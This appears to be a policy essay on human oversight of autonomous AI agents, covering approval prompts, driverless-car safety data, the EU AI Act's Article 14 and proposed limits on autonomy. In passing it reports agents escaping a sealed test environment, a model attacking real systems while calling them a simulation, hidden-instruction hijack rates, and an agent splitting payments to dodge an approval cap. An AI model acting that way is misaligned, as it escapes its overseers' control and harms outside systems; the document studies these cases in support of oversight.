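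All this is evidence against asking people to approve each action, but it doesn't support removing their authority over the agent, because in auto mode a person still sets the task, can interrupt the work, and gets the approval prompts back after repeated blocks. When the check stopped the public upload, the user was asked what to do next. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which implies that human judgement is still useful.

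Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are also sceptical of approval prompts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, and that people can and should stay in control of it. They expect that requiring a person to approve every action would usually fail, because the person would approve actions without checking them or a less safe competitor would win the business. But they regard this as an extreme form of oversight and recommend less extreme ones, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Anthropic's findings about its testers are therefore compatible with keeping people in control.

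### A ban could target the wrong property

The damage an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related objection to laws that label whole fields, such as insurance, as high-risk. An insurer might use AI both to decide claims and to read scanned forms, and the first use is far more consequential. They also object to laws that classify systems only as fully automated or not. Such a law gives a company no credit for good monitoring if nobody approves each decision.

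A simple formula shows how much of an agent's risk depends on its reviewer:

expected harm per hour = n × q × (1 − s) × L

An agent's expected harm per hour is the number of dangerous actions it attempts, multiplied by the share that nobody stops and by the average loss when one gets through. If a person is the only safeguard and catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, removing that person multiplies the expected harm by 1/(1 − 0.136), or about 1.16. If the person catches 76%, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the clearest prompts, removing them multiplies it by about four. A backup that reduces the average loss from $100,000 to $1,000 cuts the expected harm by 99% with either reviewer.

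But an agent can change the other terms in the formula. OpenAI's agents started their July test in a sealed environment, where L looked very small, and then got out. A company can also be wrong about what its agent can reach, as Anthropic was when it believed its test environments were offline. A backup helps only if somebody notices the loss before the backup expires. Being able to stop an agent protects against mistakes in all these estimates, so it is most valuable when the company has misjudged them.

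This argument is therefore a strong objection to a ban on every agent that writes and runs code, but a weak one to a rule for agents that could do serious, irreversible damage before anyone could stop them, because such a rule is already based on permissions, stakes and reversibility.

### Some work is too fast for people

A radio signal takes about three to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so people on Earth can't approve braking in time to stop a rover from sliding down a slope. Analysts at the US supercomputing centre that Yang, Chen and colleagues studied took almost three and a half hours after the first alert to recognise a night-time break-in. Software could have cut the intruder's connection at once.

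It couldn't sensibly do this for every alert, though, because almost none of the centre's thousands of daily alerts came from successful attacks. Automatic blocking makes sense when a wrong block is easy to reverse. A scientist who loses a connection by mistake can phone to get it back, but one whose machine the software has wiped may lose months of work. The need for speed is a good argument for letting software cut connections without human approval, but a much weaker one for letting an agent choose any response.

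Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real tasks need superhuman speed. One exception they give is controlling a nuclear reactor, where engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole system. They also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part. The response included circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically under conditions that people set in advance, so nobody has to react within a second.

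### The evidence from driverless cars

At 40 miles an hour a car travels about 18 metres a second, so nobody could approve each turn of the wheel from a distance. Driverless cars are also one of the few cases in which researchers can compare injuries with and without a person in control. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several US cities. They are Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation, which means they can drive without a human only in certain places and conditions.

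The latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched the two groups by location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections in which someone reported an injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also injured fewer pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and their crash rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types. Waymo supplied the mileage and features the study on its website.

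Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes, including doubtful ones, in about 50 million miles. That is about 1.3 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%.

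The benefit varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Injury crashes fell by 81% overall, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so no occupant could be injured. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a fairly serious crash injures someone. The 68% figure is less affected by this problem because it counts crashes whether or not they injured anyone.

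Waymo has since reported 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Its figures imply about 183 such crashes instead of about 1,024.

These comparisons exclude freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to fix the problem. So a driverless system can be safer than human drivers on average and still fail in particular situations, including some that its safety record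 doesn't cover.

### How far the comparison with cars holds

The most useful lesson from cars may be that partial supervision has its own dangers. IIHS notes that people who supervise partly automated cars can get tired of watching and often trust the technology too much. If reviewers of agents behave the same way, a company might do better with an agent that is safe without review than with one that relies on it. The company would first need evidence that the agent is safe without review, and such evidence is much easier to collect for cars than for agents.

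It is harder to measure how often AI agents cause harm than how often automated cars crash. Driving is one task, a crash is usually obvious, and US companies have to report crashes involving their automated cars. Even so, Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish enough mileage data. Agents do thousands of different tasks, and a leaked password may go unnoticed for months. Companies also rarely publish both how many actions their agents take and how many of those actions cause harm.

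Car companies also remove the driver in stages. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, a company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy an ordinary car, as Fredly (2026) reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. That mileage can't prove much by itself, because at the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study, a driver would average only 0.2 police-reported crashes in 50,000 miles. A car could pass without being any safer than a person. But the company must also present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe, whereas an online shop can give an agent its database password without any such process.

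Most importantly, people can still stop the cars. Waymo staff assist them remotely, and the state can take away a company's permission to drive. Cruise, a former competitor, lost its permits to deploy cars and to test them without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence for letting a well-tested system work without supervision inside fixed limits, but not for giving up the power to stop it.

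### The benefits of unattended work

An agent that asks for approval at two in the morning may do nothing until somebody wakes up. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has research agents that work overnight and return finished code changes for engineers to review in the morning. Adobe, a software company, uses an agent to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. The lost output would be a real drawback of a law that prevented this kind of work.

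Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). But it doesn't describe a randomised comparison, so the teams that adopted auto mode may already have been more productive or keener on AI. They may also have split their work into smaller changes. Anthropic also sells the product and gives no measure of the code's quality.

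Quality could easily suffer. If a team gets 25% more changes and no extra time to review them, each change gets 20% less review time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who missed a hidden defect had generally spent less time on the task. Even if reviewers catch the same share of defects as before, 25% more defects will reach the finished product. A fair test would assign teams to auto mode at random, then count bugs and reversed changes as well as pull requests.

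Small, frequent gains can also hide the risk of a rare, large loss. Suppose the online shop's agents produce extra work worth $10,000 a month, and losing the order records would cost $500,000. The extra work is worth the risk only if it raises the monthly chance of that loss by less than two percentage points. A programmer could see the gain in the first month but might wait years to learn whether the risk was too high.

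Companies can also get these benefits while keeping some human review. At both Nuro and Adobe, engineers receive the finished changes for review. In the shop, reviewing the riskiest actions takes a second person only a few minutes an hour, so dropping that review would save very little. Other companies might save more, especially if they make many irreversible decisions that can't wait, but they would need to show that the savings outweigh the added risk.

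### If careful developers hold back

A developer who refuses to build fully autonomous agents might leave the market to someone less careful. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against nonproliferation, their term for policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training gets cheaper as methods and hardware improve. Enforcement would therefore need extraordinary international cooperation and increasingly harsh measures. Nonproliferation would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one flaw in a popular model could expose everyone who relied on it.

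They develop the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the same institute. Controls on nuclear weapons work as well as they do partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they think restrictions could delay wide access to a new capability by a few months at most. To delay it longer, a government would have to impose more and more restrictions, perhaps including limits on what research people could publish. They point out that the US government once opened a criminal investigation into a programmer for releasing software for encryption, which now protects online banking.

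They would rather invest in resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. In cybersecurity, this includes paying people who report flaws and helping hospitals and schools defend their systems. Keeping backups and using passwords that can be cancelled quickly would limit the damage an agent could do to a company, no matter who built the agent. Some people who reject their general view of AI share part of this conclusion. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that controlling AI will take technical breakthroughs, but also that the United States must not slow the development of its defensive capabilities while its adversaries improve their attacks.

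But a rule about fully autonomous agents could leave people free to build powerful models and still require a bank that connects an agent to customers' accounts to show that it can stop the agent. An inspector could test this by asking the bank to halt a harmless run, without settling what "autonomy" means. Nobody could enforce the rule against everyone who runs a freely available model at home, but the bank controls access to its accounts, so the rule could still work where an agent could do a lot of damage.

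Narayanan and Kapoor support regulation of this general kind. They describe how American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear more of the cost. They also think Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. On their account, careful companies don't have to lose to reckless ones, because the law can penalise recklessness.

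They also argue that countries have little reason to compete by allowing unsafe AI, since most accidents hurt people nearby. This argument applies better to taxis than to agents on the internet. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published reached 15 outside systems, and its victims could have been in any country. Governments will therefore need to coordinate to some extent, and the fear that work will move abroad has some basis.

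Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect people to hand over control. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of directing and overseeing AI, mainly because poorly controlled systems will make too many mistakes to be good business. They also expect organisations to try a system in less critical work before trusting it with important decisions. Recent experience casts some doubt on their views. Many Claude Code users turn permission checks off, so people don't always choose to keep control. The 2026 break-ins happened during developers' own tests, although Narayanan and Kapoor see AI's risks as arising mainly when organisations put it to use.

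### Will better alignment make oversight unnecessary?

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. If it worked well enough, reviewing an agent's actions would be a waste of time. There is some evidence that training can do more than an added check. Trajectory Labs' hidden instructions almost never worked against Anthropic's latest models, even without permission checks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they worked 19% of the time without checks and 5.8% with an automated reviewer. The unchecked Claude models were therefore harder to hijack than the checked OpenAI model. (Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.)

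Resisting one kind of attack is only part of what a developer would have to show. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one action in a million does serious harm. If it sees no harmful actions at all, it needs about

N = 3 / (p × d)

representative actions, where p is the highest acceptable rate of harm and d is the share of harmful actions that its reviewers or monitors would notice. With perfect detection, the developer needs 3 million actions. If it notices only 13.6%, it needs about 22 million. So a developer who wants to prove that an agent doesn't need oversight must first oversee it very well.

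Those actions must also resemble real use, and the agent must behave as it would outside a test. That is hard to guarantee, since Claude Mythos 5 described its surroundings as a simulation while it was attacking real systems. A new model or set of tools would need new evidence. Even one harmful action in a million is too many for some purposes. The shop's 20 agents, together taking 1,200 actions an hour day and night, would reach a million in about five weeks.

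Mitchell and colleagues reply that perfect agents aren't realistic, because agents work among people whose needs conflict. A customer may want a refund that the shop doesn't want to give, and no amount of training will let an agent satisfy both. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often lacks the context to judge whether an action is harmful. A model that writes a persuasive email may be unable to tell whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal passwords.

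Developers also rely on oversight to discover that a model is misaligned. Anthropic learned about its models' break-ins by searching old records, and without those records it might never have known. As misbehaviour gets rarer, finding it takes more searching. If one transcript in 100,000 contained something serious, staff who read 50 random transcripts a week would find one about every 38 years, so they would need good automated monitors to choose what they read. Better alignment could justify fewer approval prompts, but it would make those monitors and records more important.

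### Three different claims

People who say autonomous agents should be legal could mean at least three things. The most modest is that companies should be free to let agents work unattended within limits. The evidence for this is good when the limits have been tested and somebody can stop the agent. Approval prompts catch few dangerous actions, some decisions can't wait for a person, and Waymo's cars show that an unsupervised system can be safer than the people it replaces.

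A much stronger claim is that companies should be free to run agents that no one can stop. Speed and productivity don't require this, since an off-switch doesn't slow an agent down unless someone uses it. The best reason to remove the switch is probably security, because an intruder could use it to disable an agent that defends the company's systems. But the company could require two people to approve a shutdown, or have the agent's access expire unless someone renews it. Either would be safer than an agent that its owners can't stop when they discover a mistake.

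Opposing all legal restrictions is a separate position. Someone could want agents to work all night without approval and still want the law to require a working off-switch. Similarly, California lets Waymo's cars drive without a human driver but can order them off the freeway. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to restricting access don't apply to such a law. A company that runs a dangerous agent also puts other people at risk, and the shop's customers never agreed to let an agent experiment with their data.

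## What do laws require, and what limits on autonomy are proposed?

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require some AI systems to allow human oversight, including an off-switch or something like it. The requirement will apply only to "high-risk" systems, and although the law has passed, nobody has to comply with this article yet.

A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws (a medical device, for example). It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a sensitive use in one of eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. An agent that only fixes tax bugs for an online shop probably isn't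 high-risk, but one that ranks the shop's job applicants probably is.

### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use (paragraph 1). Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, it must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a more autonomous agent needs stronger oversight. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

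Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Agents make each item harder.

| Clause | What an overseer must be able to do | Difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The log of one task can take half an hour to read |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | An overseer can know about the bias and still miss errors |
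| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A right answer can come from a wrong method |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Nobody can unsend an email or take back a leaked password |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A delete command can finish before anyone presses the button |

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 sets no other minimum number of reviewers, no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that reviewers must catch.

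Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object in *Regulating AI Agents* that paragraph 4 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions, a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. Somebody has to predict what should trigger an automatic kill-switch, and a rollback is possible only if there is a safe earlier state to return to.

These difficulties don't necessarily make the rule a bad one. A strict reading of Article 14 would keep an agent out of high-risk work unless people can understand and stop it, which may be what the law should do. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" make a strict reading less certain, because a provider could argue that full control of its agent isn't appropriate.

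Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if serious risks appear. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it doesn't clearly require deployers to adopt the oversight measures the provider specifies. That is debatable, since deployers must follow the provider's instructions. A company that ignored an instruction to have a second person approve payments would struggle to claim that it had complied, though vague instructions would give it much more leeway.

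### When the duties apply

The EU postponed Article 14 of the AI Act in July 2026, just before it was due to start applying. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives two reasons. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
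| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its compliance date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agent companies often replace the underlying model several times a year, so if a new model counts as a significant change, few agents will stay exempt for long.

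Other parts of the Act already cover agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to include agents, though agents are not a separate legal category. The Act bans harmful manipulation, and since August 2026 its transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also manage the dangers of agentic use. A voluntary code explains how and lists loss of control as a risk. Gardhouse and colleagues point out, however, that it doesn't discuss specific ways of controlling agents, such as emergency stops. None of these rules requires a person to review what an agent does.

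### General-purpose agents

A company might sell one agent for writing code, booking travel and screening job applicants. Under the EU AI Act, whether that agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Many general office agents would therefore be high-risk, but a provider that consistently sold its agent only for programming could probably avoid the label. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the EU's Court of Justice.

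Customers can take on these duties too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider. If the shop bought a coding agent and used it to rank job applicants, it might have to ensure that people could oversee the agent effectively. The shop would then depend on the agent's original developer for much of the information it needed.

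### Is it enough to approve nearly everything?

If the shop's reviewer approved 97% of the agent's requests, that alone wouldn't breach Article 14, because most requests are safe. It is harder to judge whether a reviewer who approves requests without reading them would breach it.

A provider could argue that it had still complied, because paragraph 4 requires a system that enables people to understand and override it, and this system would do so even if the reviewer never used the controls. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that sending every action to a reviewer meets the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose.

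The better argument is that such a system fails paragraph 1. A person who gets a request from an agent every three seconds can't oversee it effectively, whatever controls the interface provides, and paragraph 3 requires stronger oversight for more autonomous agents. A provider that designed the agent for that workload would have trouble defending it, but would have a better defence if the deployer created the workload by giving one person 20 agents. No court has had to settle this, because the duties don't apply yet.

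An inspector couldn't tell from the approval rate whether a reviewer was careful. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and each refuses 30, for an approval rate of 97%. The careful one refuses all ten dangerous requests and 20 safe ones. The other refuses 30 at random, which stops an average of 0.3 dangerous requests.

### How oversight rules can backfire

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks rules like this can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made two main criticisms. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they often can't. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm and reassure the public that a person makes the final decision.

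Green wrote about government algorithms, many of which give an official a score or recommendation. Experiments on agents support his first criticism at least as strongly, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. His second criticism is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it couldn't have promised human oversight.

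The EU's draft guidelines, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), rule out an exemption from the high-risk rules for a provider that has only added "a requirement for human involvement". A company therefore can't avoid those rules by putting a nominal approver at the end of an automated process. But once it accepts that its system is high-risk, it could still use the same approver to make weak oversight look adequate.

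The approver may also take the blame, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls being a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested it had closed. Many accounts blamed the operators, although they had misleading information.

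An approval prompt creates a similar risk. If the shop's agent asks to run "python3 setup.py" and the script deletes the orders, the log will record that the programmer approved it. It may not record that the programmer received 60 requests that hour, or that the prompt never mentioned the database. Article 14 reduces this risk somewhat by placing its duties on companies rather than on individual reviewers, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the person who pressed "approve".

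### A duty to prove that oversight works

Green proposes instead that a government agency be required to show, before using an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would get to review both claims before the agency could proceed. This would address much of the criticism of oversight rules, because a company or agency could no longer satisfy the law just by naming a reviewer.

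For agents, the evidence could come from planted errors. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that reviewers catch more than 80% of dangerous actions, the reviewers would pass by catching all 14 of 14 planted actions (0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04) or 21 of 22. The test would have to run under the normal workload, and somebody other than the company should choose the errors, because the company could plant only obvious ones. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) already turns Article 14 into checks, including whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, and planted errors would be a good way to carry out that check.

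US federal laboratory rules let a technician who screens cervical smears by eye examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Those 100 slides must be spread over at least eight hours, which allows almost five minutes for each. Technicians also take regular proficiency tests, and a second person rechecks at least a tenth of the smears judged normal. Smears are easier to standardise than agents' actions, but the rules show that a law can limit reviewers' workload and require tests of their accuracy.

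Some companies would fail. They could then give the agent narrower permissions or rely more on automated checks. Article 14 allows providers to build safeguards into the system, but it also requires that people be able to oversee it, even where software catches far more errors than they do. A duty to prove that the whole arrangement works would let companies choose whichever combination of people and software was safest.

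### Singapore, the United States and China

Singapore's framework is guidance, not law, but it covers agents in every field and companies can use it now. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before deployment, and requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends that companies regularly audit their human oversight to check that it still works, which Article 14 doesn't explicitly require.

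IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026, adding case studies of how organisations deal with problems such as automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that the framework also warns of alert fatigue and suggests auditing indicators such as how often people override the agent. A sudden fall in overrides might mean that reviewers have stopped reading. But as with approval rates, a company would need to plant errors to know whether reviewers were overriding the right actions.

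One of the framework's four aims is to "make humans meaningfully accountable". Elish's work suggests that a reviewer should be held accountable for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to make a different one.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have a national law in force that sets general requirements for human oversight of agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The act doesn't require anyone to review an agent's individual actions.

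California's privacy regulations on automated decisions address careless approval more clearly than Article 14 does. They cover important decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan, and businesses must comply from January 2027. A human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If someone clicks "approve" without reading the output, the law therefore treats the decision as automated. The regulations wouldn't apply to an agent that deletes the shop's order records.

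China's 2023 measures on generative AI mainly regulate services that produce content for the public. The country's Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse decisions made by a machine alone if those decisions affect them significantly. Because this right covers only fully automated decisions, organisations have an incentive to add a person who has no effect on the outcome, as Green argues about similar rules elsewhere.

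### Limits on development

Some proposals would apply before anyone deploys an agent. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, argue that fully autonomous agents should not be developed. AI companies could also agree on capability thresholds that a company may pass only after showing that it has adequate safeguards.

Such limits would need a measure of ability. One candidate is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

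perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words, or parts of words, in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. If the model always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity would be 10. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum that models could not go below without new safeguards.

Limiting how well a model predicts text gives regulators a single number that is easy to compare, but it may be the wrong measure of what an agent can do. Training that rewards a model for successful results can make an agent much better at finishing tasks without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay within the limit while its agents became far more capable.

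An agreement between companies would bind only those that joined, unless governments turned it into law. It also doesn't directly address review capacity, because a model well within the limit could still power 20 coding agents that propose 1,200 actions an hour. The required safeguards could address this if companies had to show that their reviewers and monitors could handle the number of agents they planned to run.

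### Limits on deployment

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on levels of autonomy proposes certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent never exceeds a given level. The body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit such as METR, or a company, would run its own tests before issuing a certificate.

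The essay also suggests how to measure an agent's level. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it reached the target success rate, it would be at Level 5, the highest. Otherwise they would repeat the tasks with a person approving actions (Level 4), then giving advice (Level 3), and so on until the agent reached the target. An agent that has to wait for approval would get stuck in the first round, so the test could confirm that it waits.

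The certificate would apply only to one model, set of tools and environment. If the shop gave a certified coding agent a new tool for changing the order database, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though minor changes could go through a quicker process. Renewal is useful because a new tool can change what an agent is able to damage, but frequent product updates could make it expensive.

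*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* doesn't propose making the certificates compulsory. Banks and online platforms could enforce them by refusing uncertified agents access, and a government could require them for some uses. But they would do little to ensure that people can keep up with reviewing requests, because a Level 4 certificate would show that the agent asks for approval but not that anyone reads the request. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at that level. To address this, a certificate could also state how many requests the agent makes per hour and how many agents one person may supervise.

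### Limits on particular uses

The talks on autonomous weapons are the clearest precedent for trying to agree on international limits on a particular use of autonomy. Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and a group of government experts there has worked on possible elements of an agreement. Countries have long disagreed about whether the rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

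The text of any agreement would determine what inspectors measure and who enforces the rules. A requirement that a person approve each target could fail in the same way as an approval prompt. An operator who gets a new target every 20 seconds probably can't exercise judgement, while one with an hour to check a single target can. To protect human judgement, the rules would have to cover how much time and information the operator has, as well as the final decision.

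The talks also show that this route can be slow. They have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty, even though the dangers of this use are unusually obvious. A government can regulate a use within its own borders much faster, as California has done with driverless cars.

### Limits on permissions

A rule could instead limit what agents may do without approval, whatever model they run on. It might ban agents from turning off their own logs, require a second person to approve irreversible actions, and make agents' passwords expire unless somebody renews them. Singapore's framework recommends some measures of this kind, and a regulator could make them binding for banks or hospitals.

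An inspector could check much of this by looking at access settings to see whether an agent can delete records, and at logs to see how many requests each reviewer received and how long they spent on them. Financial supervisors already inspect banks' controls, so they could enforce such rules for banks. For ordinary online shops, payment companies or insurers would more likely enforce the rules, by making the controls a condition of doing business.

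Limits on agents' permissions can address review capacity most directly, because the same rule can reduce the number of decisions that need human review and cap how many each reviewer receives. A company that reached the cap would have to hire more reviewers, run fewer agents or remove the agents' dangerous permissions.

Companies and agents could still get around a badly written rule. If only payments above $10,000 needed approval, an agent could split a $50,000 payment into six smaller ones, even without meaning to evade the rule. The limit should apply to an agent's total daily spending, and the bank's software should enforce it without relying on the agent to ask for approval.
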